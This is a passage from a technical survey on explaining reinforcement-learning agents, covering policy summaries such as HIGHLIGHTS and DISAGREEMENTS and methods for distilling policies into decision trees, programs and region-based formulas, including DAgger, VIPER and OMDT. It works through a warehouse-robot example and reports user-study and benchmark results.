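- Imitation: the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. The program repeatedly adds the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions for the remaining states.
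- Reward inference: the viewer works out what the agent is trying to achieve and then plans as the agent would. The program picks runs that rule out as many wrong ideas about the reward as possible.

The second model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let w be the weights, and let μ(s, a) be the discounted totals of the features that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. If the agent chooses a when it could have chosen a′, then

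w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′) ) ≥ 0

Each observed choice rules out some possible weights. The program searches for a small set of runs that rules out all the weights the full policy would rule out.

For the warehouse robot, the imitation method has the opposite bias to HIGHLIGHTS. If the viewer recognises the three kinds of state, one routine example lets them predict the robot's action in 90% of its experience, and adding a low-battery example raises this to 98%. The obstacle example comes third, so a two-example summary omits it. A viewer who saw only the central states of the five HIGHLIGHTS clips would predict "stop" everywhere and be right 2% of the time. Both summaries are accurate about the states they show, but the imitation summary is better for predicting an ordinary day, and the HIGHLIGHTS summary is better for judging how the robot handles danger.

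Lage and colleagues then tested the summaries on 147 people. One task used a simulator of HIV treatment, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. The other used a grid of coloured tiles, some of which the agent sought and some of which it avoided. Participants studied a summary and then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the participants and for the simulated viewers on the same states.

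| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| People with the imitation summary | 45% | 38% |
| People with the reward-inference summary | 33% | 37% |
| Simulated viewers with the summary made for them | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Simulated viewers with the other summary | 33% | 11–22% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |

Matching the summary to the viewer made a large difference in simulation. With people, it helped only in the HIV task, where 78% of participants described comparing the new patient with similar ones in the summary. In the grid task, 27% described working out the agent's goal and 15% described copying similar cases, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who worked out the goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who copied. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and people who think in terms of goals may have been better at the task anyway.

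Even with the best summary, people mispredicted more than half of the agent's actions, perhaps partly because they used different features than the simulated viewers did. Some participants thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it responded only to the tiles' colours.

### Showing where two agents differ

People often need to choose between two agents, but separate summaries can leave out the differences between them. Suppose a new version of the warehouse robot still stops for obstacles and recharges when its battery is low, but takes slower routes between shelves. HIGHLIGHTS would pick the same obstacle scenes for both versions, so viewers would see no difference.

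The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm in *I Don't Think So* looks for states in which two agents choose different actions. One agent, the leader, controls the simulation, and at every step the algorithm checks which action the other would choose. When they disagree, the algorithm lets the second agent continue for a few steps and records where it goes. It then returns to the point of disagreement and resumes the leader's run, which requires a simulator that can restore an earlier state. Afterwards, the agents swap roles, because each of them reaches different states.

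Many disagreements don't matter. Two cars might overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how much the final states of the two short runs differ in value:

importance = | V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state) |

V(s) is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good state s is, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A disagreement ranks high if both agents estimate that the state one of them ended up in is better than the state the other ended up in.

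The researchers tested this with 74 participants and three agents that played Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road and a river. The agents scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs of agents, participants identified the better one significantly more often from disagreements than from separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Much of the worse performance in the HIGHLIGHTS condition may be due to a single clip of the best agent leaping between logs, which some participants took as indecision.

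A second study, with 45 participants and agents driving on a motorway, gave weaker results. Disagreement clips led to significantly better answers in one of the two comparisons, mostly because all five HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent rewarded for keeping its distance happened to show it in the right-hand lane, the lane its rival was rewarded for using. In the other comparison, disagreement clips did worse on one question because they happened to show an agent on an empty stretch of road. Coincidences like these can change what people conclude about a policy when a summary has only five clips.

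A summary of disagreements also leaves out everything the agents have in common, including shared faults. If both versions of the robot drive into glass doors, the summary will not include a clip of a collision.

The same idea can help people judge whether an update has improved an agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small board. After each round of corrections, the program proposed a new policy from six trained in advance. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change. One group saw them on the board they had just given feedback on, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and got every update automatically.

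In the control group, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, so accepting every update would have been right about two thirds of the time. The test was whether people noticed the harmful ones. When an update lowered the average score, participants who saw the board with the greatest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the feedback board again. Yet the second group gave higher ratings to the statement that the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

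Showing the board where the two policies' scores differ most can also mislead viewers. A new policy might be slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on one, and viewers would see only the one. The program has to score both policies on many boards to find the greatest difference, so it could report the two averages instead. Clips are more useful when people care about something the score leaves out, but Solomon and colleagues didn't test this, because they judged every choice by the score.

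### Frequency and the agent's own estimates

A HIGHLIGHTS summary shows what the agent does in important states but not how often it reaches them. Viewers who see five clips of the warehouse robot stopping can't tell whether it meets an obstacle every minute or once a week. Some participants in Amir and Amir's study based their choice of agent on a single event, such as Pacman being caught, and the researchers concluded that a summary should convey how likely its states are.

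The simplest remedy is a caption, such as "2% of the robot's decisions are like this one". The engineer has to define what counts as similar and can then count the cases in the log. She can also add a few random clips, labelled as random. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses selection criteria beyond importance, and compares summaries based on a single criterion with a summary that includes one clip for each of several criteria. According to Huber and colleagues, summaries based on such criteria have helped people identify where an agent spends most of its time and where it needs more training.

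The other bias is harder to correct. HIGHLIGHTS takes its importance scores from the agent's own Q-values, so it can miss a danger that the agent hasn't learned about. Suppose a second warehouse robot has never learned that collisions are costly:

| Robot near an obstacle | Q(go) | Q(stop) | Q(charge) | Action | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned about collisions | −90 | 10 | 0 | stop | 100 |
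| Has not learned about collisions | 10 | 9 | 8 | go | 2 |

The second robot drives into pallets, but its network rates these states as no more important than routine ones. If the robot handles low batteries correctly, its HIGHLIGHTS summary may consist of five clips of it going to charge. That summary would look reassuring because the importance ratings used to choose the clips don't reflect the robot's worst fault.

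Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents, which helps if at least one of them has learned about the danger. The engineer can also measure the Q-values instead of trusting the network's estimates. She puts the simulator in the state, forces each action in turn, lets the robot continue under its own policy and averages the returns. For the second robot, going would return about −90. Stopping would be about as bad, because the robot would drive on at the next step. Charging would take it away from the pallet and might return close to 0, so the state's measured importance would be about 90 and it would enter the summary.

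This check can also fail. If the robot could only go or stop, both actions would end in the same collision, and the measured gap would be close to zero in the most dangerous state. The engineer should also include clips from the runs with the lowest returns. The environment determines those returns, so they reflect collisions regardless of what the robot's network predicts.

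## Distilling the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree gives an action for every state, so readers don't have to guess what the agent does in situations they haven't seen, as they would after watching five clips of it. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf contains an action. To find the action for a state, the reader starts at the top and follows the result of each comparison down to a leaf.

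The usual algorithm for growing a tree from examples is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees. It tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that leaves the purest groups. A common measure of a group's impurity is the Gini index:

impurity = 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of examples in the group with action k

The impurity is zero when all examples in a group have the same action. CART then splits each new group in the same way until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit. It never revises an earlier split.

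The simplest way to distil the warehouse robot's policy is to run CART on the log of 1,000 decisions. Splitting on the battery reading first leaves an average impurity of 0.039, and splitting on the range reading first leaves 0.147, so CART puts the battery at the top. In the finished tree, the robot charges if the battery is low, otherwise stops if an obstacle is close, and otherwise goes. The tree matches all 1,000 decisions.

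A tree that checks the range sensor first also matches all 1,000 logged decisions. The two trees differ only when the battery is low and an obstacle is close, a combination that never occurred in the log. In that case, one tree predicts that the robot will stop and the other that it will head for the charger, and the log cannot show which it would do.

### Why copying recorded decisions fails

Training on a log of the original policy's decisions is called behaviour cloning. Its main weakness is that the tree's mistakes take it to states that the log doesn't contain. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an example from Super Mario Bros. They trained a controller to copy a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The controller often got stuck against an obstacle. The program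 had never been in that position, so the data contained no example of getting out, and recording more of the program's play didn't help.

Let ε be the probability that the copy makes a mistake in a state the original visits, and let T be the number of steps in a run. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the copy's extra cost is at most

T²ε

The bound grows with T² because the copy has T chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake it may be in unfamiliar states and get every remaining step wrong. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the copy could make up to 10 mistakes per run on average. If its error rate were also 0.001 in the states it visits itself, it would average only 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that the number of mistakes does grow this fast in some problems.

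### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The imitating model, here a tree, is called the student. In its simplest form, the algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the original policy and record each state with the action it took.
2. Train a student on these pairs.
3. Run the student and record the states that it visits.
4. Label each of these states with the action that the original policy would take there, and add the pairs to the data.
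5. Train a new student on all the data so far.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then return the student that does best in validation.

Step 4 is the important one because it supplies the missing examples. When the student gets stuck against an obstacle, the algorithm records that state with the action the original policy would take there, not the student's action. This requires a simulator and a policy that the engineer can query in any state. If one of her trees leads the robot into an aisle where its battery is low and an obstacle is close, the policy's action there also shows which of the two trees was right.

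The early students can fill the data with near-copies of the same failure, so Ross and colleagues also tried letting the original policy choose some of the actions in step 3, with a probability that halved in each round. In Mario, this raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on levels about 4,250 long. In a racing game where a kart could fall off the track, adding more laps didn't reduce the number of falls when the student only copied a human driver. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each.

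Those students were linear controllers. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled neural networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, behaviour cloning gave lower returns than DAgger.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much one mistake can cost. Let u be the largest amount that a single wrong action can lose if the original policy takes over afterwards. With enough rounds, one of the students satisfies

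return lost ≤ uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the average error of the best possible student on all the states collected. If the original policy can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can forfeit the rest of the run, as when a balancing pole falls over, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

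### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some matter far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which adds the original policy's Q-values. Its inputs are the simulator, the original policy π*, its Q-values, a number of rounds N and a number of runs per round M. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D, and treat the original policy as student number zero.
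2. Run the latest student M times. Label every state it visits with the original policy's action.
3. Add these pairs to D.
4. Draw a new dataset D′ from D, choosing each pair with probability proportional to its weight w(s).
5. Train a tree on D′ with CART.
6. After N rounds of steps 2 to 5, return the tree that does best in validation.

The weight is the gap between the value of the state and its lowest Q-value:

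w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a

V(s) is the expected return when the original policy chooses the action. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, w(s) is the same as state importance, the quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. The resampling has this effect on the warehouse robot's log:

| Kind of state | Number | Share of the log | Weight of each | Total weight | Expected share after resampling |
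|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 90% | 2 | 1,800 | 39% |
| Low battery | 80 | 8% | 10 | 800 | 17% |
| Close obstacle | 20 | 2% | 100 | 2,000 | 43% |

The obstacle states rise from 2% of the data to about 43% (2,000 of 4,600). CART now puts the range sensor at the top of the tree, because that split leaves an impurity of 0.24, compared with 0.41 for the battery.

The weights matter more when the tree is too small to get everything right. Suppose the engineer allows only one split:

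| Single split | Decisions that match the robot | Value lost over the 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery: charge, otherwise go | 98% | 20 × 100 = 2,000 |
| Close obstacle: stop, otherwise go | 92% | 80 × 10 = 800 |

Without weights, CART chooses the battery split, and an agent following the resulting tree drives into obstacles. With weights, CART chooses the range split, and the agent never charges. Low-battery states would then become much more common, and their share of the data would grow in the next round.

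A tree trained on resampled data can mislead anyone who reads frequencies from it. Tree-drawing software often prints the share of training examples that reach each leaf. In the VIPER tree, the "stop" leaf would show about 43%, although the robot stops in 2% of its decisions. The engineer should instead run the robot's original log through the finished tree and print the share of logged decisions that reach each leaf.

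Step 6 also needs care, because when 80 trees are compared on a few test runs, the best score is probably partly due to luck. Kohler and colleagues therefore ran their selected policies again on 100 new episodes and reported those returns.

When an agent has no Q-values to supply the weights, Bastani and colleagues replace each action's Q-value with the logarithm of the action's probability. The reimplementation of VIPER in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the network's scores for its two most likely actions. Both substitutes measure how strongly the policy prefers some actions to others, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. An agent can be almost certain about a routine move and less certain in front of an obstacle, and the substitute weights would then make the tree prioritise fitting the routine states.

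### What the guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a performance bound for Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER. With high probability, one of its N students satisfies

return lost ≤ Tε_N + a term that hardly grows with T

Here ε_N is the average weighted error of the best possible student on the collected states. The bound no longer includes the factor u, because each mistake is now weighted by the stakes in its own state. For the warehouse robot, u is 100, so DAgger's bound counts every mistake as 100 points, even a harmless pause in an empty aisle. The Q-DAgger bound counts that pause as at most 2 points.

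The proof of VIPER's bound assumes that the number of rounds grows with the square of the run length, that the Q-values are correct, and that the student's training loss is convex, which lets a learning algorithm do nearly as well as the best student in hindsight. Trees don't have a convex loss, and VIPER runs CART in each round as a heuristic, so the bound doesn't apply to the trees it produces.

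Even where the bound holds, it guarantees little if no student of the permitted size can imitate the policy well. The better of the two single-split trees still loses 0.8 points per decision on the logged states, and this poor fit would raise ε_N for trees of that size.

### When the better match earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which higher agreement goes with lower return. A small version has 19 positions in a row, numbered −9 to 9. The agent starts at 0 and has 30 steps. From position −8 it can step down to a prize of 30 points. Position −9 is a dead end worth nothing, and position 9 is worth 29.5. Trying an unavailable move ends the run.

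The original policy walks left to −8 and then steps down. Suppose that the student can only always go left or always go right.

| Policy | Decisions that match the original | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original | all | 30 |
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

A policy that always goes left makes one mistake, at −8, and loses everything, while one that always goes right is wrong at every position except the last but loses only half a point.

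The exact loss of a decision separates the two:

ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, student's action)

This is the return lost if the student chooses one action and the original policy then takes over. Stepping right from position 0 loses nothing, because there is still time to walk back to the prize. Only the step from 8 to 9 loses any return, and it loses 0.5. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these losses over the student's own run equals the return the student loses relative to the original policy, which here is 0.5 for going right and 30 for going left.

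VIPER's weights don't reproduce this result because they depend on the worst available action instead of the one the student takes. At every position from −8 to 8, the worst action ends the run or leads to the dead end, and so loses all 30 points. These positions therefore all have the same weight, and weighted training would still favour always going left. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), which distils a policy for lowering the quality of a busy language-model service, uses an objective closer to the exact loss. For each state, this objective multiplies how often the state occurs by the value lost through the tree's choice.

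Neither student would describe the original policy well. "It always goes left" omits the one decision that earns the reward, and "it always goes right" is wrong in almost every state. Bastani and colleagues wanted a tree that could replace the network, and for that purpose the second student is clearly better. An engineer who wants a description also has to check in which states the student disagrees with the network. Many researchers give priority to return. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, mainly tested whether a tree of depth 7 could keep its balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, and treated agreement with the original policy as secondary.

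### Results from 2018

The first VIPER experiments used fairly simple tasks. For the Atari game Pong, the trees received the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's motion instead of the screen. The original network won by 21 points, the maximum. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
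| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER achieved perfect play with trees about ten times smaller, probably because they concentrated on the critical states. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20, and winning the last point took a tree with 769. Three nodes were enough for a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart.

Continuous control was harder. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree that imitated the network controller needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014 points, while the network scored 4,189.

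In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault at that position, so proofs and counterexamples for a tree may not apply to the network.

### Searching for the best small tree

A small tree that imitates a complicated policy can waste its few nodes on states it never reaches. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show this in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes. On a 12-by-12 board, the best policy often passes through the right-hand side. VIPER's depth-3 tree used some of its leaves to copy the policy there, but it never reached that side and had too few leaves left to avoid the holes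 on the left.

Their alternative, OMDT, looks for the tree of a given depth with the highest return and doesn't imitate anything. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, and let r(s, a) be the expected reward for doing so. The program maximises

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

under two kinds of constraint. The visits have to add up, so that the agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere, after discounting:

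Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a), with the second sum over all s′ and a

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. In addition, x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree's leaf for state s names action a. A standard solver for problems with whole-number choices then searches over features, thresholds and actions together. Given enough time, it proves that no tree of that depth does better.

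Vos and Verwer compared trees of depth 3, which have at most eight leaves, on 13 tasks. The table shows six of these tasks. A random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR, a pattern that greedy tree-growing handles badly | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
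| Restarting computers in a tree-shaped network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe against a random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks and came close to the best possible return on 8. It had trouble with the largest task, Tic-Tac-Toe. It also needs a complete list of states, transition probabilities and rewards, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator.

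*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents dtPaynt, a tool that handles larger problems. It takes a set of possible trees and computes the best policy for a looser version of the problem that covers them all. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the set. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether a tree in the set can express the policy. If none can, the tool splits the set and repeats the process on each part. On the 11 larger problems in the paper's comparison, OMDT never did better than dtPaynt at any tree depth.

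A decision tree can be produced by mapping, which means finding a tree for a given policy, or by synthesis, which means finding the best policy that a small tree can express. In one slippery maze, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. The smaller tree achieves this by avoiding one corner of the maze, where it chooses poor actions because it seldom goes there. It is therefore not an accurate description of the optimal policy in that corner.

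Synthesis can therefore show that a simple policy would be good enough for the task, which may be a reason to replace the network, but it doesn't show the engineer what the network does. Even two optimal policies can differ greatly in complexity. For some problems, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an optimal policy that fits in a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy from a standard solver didn't fit in a tree of depth 5.

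The same tool can shrink an existing tree by replacing one branch at a time with a smaller one. On a network-protocol problem with 1.5 million states, it reduced a tree from 236 internal nodes to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. On another problem, it only reduced a tree from 841 nodes to 452.

Other researchers have worked without a complete model. *In Search of Trees* (2024) finds trees that reach a goal in the fewest steps using only a deterministic simulator, a set of starting states and a fixed list of possible thresholds. *SPOT* (2025) also argues for optimising the tree's return directly when the best policy is too complex for a small tree to imitate.

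### Trees for several agents

Distillation is also harder when agents work together, because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Suppose two warehouse robots meet in a narrow aisle, and their networks have learned that the loaded robot goes first. If a small tree for the loaded robot leaves out this rule, both robots may wait forever, even if the other robot's tree reproduces its network's policy exactly.

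Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, compared two extensions of VIPER. IVIPER trains a tree for each agent separately while the other agents keep their networks. MAVIPER trains the trees together and makes three changes:

- It collects data from runs in which all the agents use their trees.
- It weights a state by how much an agent's worst action would cost on average over the possible actions of the others.
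- It grows all the trees one level at a time. Before choosing a split, it drops examples in which too few of the agents' trees are likely to choose the right action, since one correct action is of little use if the others fail.

The experiments tested trees of depth 6 or less in three simulated worlds. When only one agent used a tree from MAVIPER and the others kept their networks, its team retained more than 75% of its original performance at depth 6 in every world. The benefit of joint training was clearest when whole teams switched to trees. In one world, two defenders had to cover two targets so that an attacker couldn't tell which was the real one. Against a range of attackers, separately trained trees succeeded 33% of the time and jointly trained ones about 77%. The jointly trained trees did better because each defender's tree mostly used the position of a different target, while both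 separately trained trees focused on the real one.

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) continues this work with a method for coordinating trees more efficiently. Its examples include the traffic signals at seven junctions in Ingolstadt.

### Pruning a finished tree

Instead of setting a strict size limit at the start, the engineer can grow a large tree and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten trained agents into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of pruning them. One limits the depth, and another turns a node into a leaf once nearly all its examples have the same action. The third, which did best in most tasks, works by trial:

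1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return. Keep the change if the return hasn't dropped by more than a set amount and is still above a fixed floor.
4. If the return is too low, restore the nodes and try each half of the batch separately.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves with the same action, which leaves the tree's behaviour unchanged, and repeat.

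For the pole-balancing task, this produced a six-leaf tree with no loss of performance. Landing a simulated spacecraft with continuous thrust was less straightforward. The original agent scored 262 on this task.

| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

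The 32-leaf tree did better than the 126-leaf tree. Pruning may have removed branches that fitted quirks of the training data, but returns vary so much between episodes that picking the best tree from such a list also favors trees that scored well by chance.

On harder tasks, the trees performed much worse than their networks even before pruning. The half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 points against the network's 8,898, and a tree for a walking robot scored 1,815 against 3,917. In the discrete-action version of the landing task, the tree outscored its network by 233 to 149, so it must have acted differently in states that affected the score.

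Pruning by visits can remove the rules for rare but critical decisions. The warehouse robot's rule for obstacles would be the first candidate for removal, since the robot uses it in only 2% of its decisions. The check on return should prevent its removal if the test runs contain obstacles. But if a different hazard arises in one run in 1,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the rule for it would probably be pruned. The engineer can prevent this by adding test runs that start near known hazards and by keeping every node where a wrong action would do serious harm.

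### Regions instead of branches

A tree with one fixed action per leaf suits an agent that chooses between stopping and going. For an agent that sets a force or a steering angle, such a tree can approximate a smooth change only with many small steps. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide the states into regions and fit a linear formula in each one. Every region has a reference point, and a state belongs to the region with the nearest reference point. This division is called a Voronoi diagram.

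The method begins with one region and a log of the original policy's decisions. In each round, it fits the formulas, then takes the states that are far enough from their reference point and scores the formula's action in each state using the critic, the original agent's network for estimating Q-values. To add regions, it clusters the states with the lowest scores and places new reference points at the cluster centres.

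The researchers compared this with a version that places new points at random. Each figure is an average over 20 trials.

| Task | Original return | Return, critic | Return, random | Regions, critic | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
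| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly reduced the number of regions, by a factor of about two to three, with similar returns on the first three tasks. On the walker, both versions fell well short of the original policy, possibly because the method trains only on that policy's runs and so has the same weakness as behaviour cloning.

In the mountain car task, a weak engine has to push a car out of a valley, which requires backing up one slope to gain speed. One trial needed only three regions. In the region around the valley floor, the force is

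F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the car's position and v is its velocity. At x = −0.5 and standing still, F is about −0.64, so the car backs up to the left. At x = −0.6 and moving right at 0.03, F is about +0.74, so it accelerates to the right. One formula thus covers both halves of the manoeuvre. In the region near the top of the hill on the right, the force is always 1, or full power.

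Choosing new regions by low Q-values may add regions where the formula already matches the original policy. For example, a lander that is about to crash has a low Q-value whatever it does. The exact loss, V(s) − Q(s, formula's action), would pick out only the states where the formula's action lowers the expected return.

The boundaries can also be hard to understand. A reader can easily check whether a battery is below 20%, but it is harder to check whether a walker's 24 readings are closer to one reference point than to 116 others. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a better description of the boundaries to future work.

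### When a tree is too large to read

The maximum number of leaves doubles with each level. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, one of depth 6 at most 64, and one of depth 15 at most 32,768. A single decision is still easy to follow in a deep tree, since at depth 15 it takes no more than 15 comparisons, but understanding the whole policy means reading all the leaves.

Kohler and colleagues measured these two kinds of effort separately. They translated each policy into plain Python code with every calculation written out, then used running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action and file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees were easier than neural networks by the first measure, but a compact network could be easier than a tree by the second. A global account needs to be readable as a whole, so a tree's short paths are not enough to make it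 a good one.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. A program can still check trees of this size, but they are too large for a person to read. The paper summarises them by counting how often each feature appears in a split. The distance to the nearest target appears most often, at 18%. These counts leave out the thresholds, the order of the tests and the actions, so they have much the same limits as a ranking of average attributions.

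A tree can also be large because of a poor choice of features rather than a complicated policy. Suppose the robot turns left whenever a pallet is to its right. If the features are the robot's position and the pallet's position, the tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits. If the difference between the positions is a feature, one split is enough. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* tests this kind of effect in a game about fetching a key and opening a door. It trains the same tree algorithms once on relative positions and once on absolute coordinates. Oblique trees, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, can also express the diagonal in one split, but weighted sums are harder to read.

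No size limit works for every task. In Kohler and colleagues' tests, the best balance of size and return came from a small neural network for landing a spacecraft and from a tree for Pong. The number of state features was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. A tree can be as small as a single leaf, as it was when Qian and colleagues distilled a Ms. Pac-Man agent that always chose the same action.

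Most of these studies measure readability by counting nodes, leaves or bytes. Ringer and Tokic point out that a larger tree with meaningful features may be easier to understand than a smaller one without them, and that only studies with people can settle this.

### Agents that see pixels

A tree trained directly on images would contain tests such as whether the pixel in row 40, column 62 is brighter than 0.3. A reader would learn almost nothing from these tests, and the ball in Pong covers different pixels each time it moves.

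The usual solution is to give the tree a list of objects. In the Pong experiment, the original network chose its actions from the screen, while the tree learned to predict those actions from the extracted positions and velocities. Saulières describes a similar method that trains a tree on the positions and images of sprites, the small images that make up a game's graphics. Kohler and colleagues used object lists for four Atari games, and found that relatively simple policies could master Pong, where the list has 20 numbers, but that none of their policies mastered Seaquest, where it has 180.

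The tree can explain the network's actions only in terms of the objects on its list. Suppose a network decides when to move based on the score at the top of the screen, but the list contains only the ball and the paddles. If the score and the ball's position usually changed together, the tree could match the network in nearly every recorded state and still wrongly attribute its moves to the ball. To check for this, the engineer can collect pairs of screens that have identical object lists but lead the network to different actions. A tree of any size built on that list will choose the same action for both screens in a pair, so it will be wrong about at least one.

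## Programs, logical rules and graphs of abstract states

An ordinary decision tree responds only to the current features, so some behaviour doesn't fit into one. The warehouse robot might need memory to wait until an aisle has been clear for three steps, or a loop to check one shelf after another until it finds a parcel. It might also follow rules about relations between objects, such as driving to the nearest charger, or about the order of events, such as always collecting a parcel before heading for the dock.

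*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller with several modes for leaving a tight parking space. In the first mode, the car drives forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front. The controller then switches to a second mode, in which the car reverses to the right, and the car keeps moving back and forth until it is clear. At the same distance from the car in front, it may drive forward or backward depending on the mode. A tree that receives only the current distances has to choose one action for both cases. The paper notes that a tree could handle both cases if the car's last action were one of its features, but then somebody has to know that the last action matters.

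### Programs in a restricted language

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) express policies in a small language designed for the purpose. It has numbers, arithmetic and two operations on past sensor readings. "Peek" returns one reading from a sensor's history, and "fold" combines several, for example by adding up the last five. The user supplies a sketch, a narrower grammar that fixes the general shape of the program.

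For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard device that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The search then works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to drive, and record the sensor histories and its actions over a lap.
2. Generate programs that fit the sketch, tune their numbers to copy the network, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
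3. Drive a lap with the current program and add the histories it meets, labelled with the network's actions, as DAgger does.
4. Among programs with a similar structure, pick the one whose actions are closest to the network's on all the data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

One result was this program for the accelerator, where r is the latest engine speed and t is a target:

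command = 3.97 (t − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 (previous r − r)

The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses two of the 29 sensors, and it also uses their past readings, so identical current readings can produce different commands. For example, when the car is in the middle and its engine speed is 0.42, the command is about +0.08 if that speed has been steady and about −0.41 if it has just risen from a steady 0.41.

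The program took 62 seconds per lap on the easier training track and 159 on the harder one, compared with the network's 54 and 110. Without the network as a guide, the search found only a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track, and it reached its 12-hour limit without finding one that could finish the harder track. Without the sketch, or without step 3, it found no program that could finish either track.

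The sketch also limits what a reader can learn about the network, because every program it allows either is a PID controller or switches between several. If the network brakes according to some other principle, the closest program will still be made of PID controllers.

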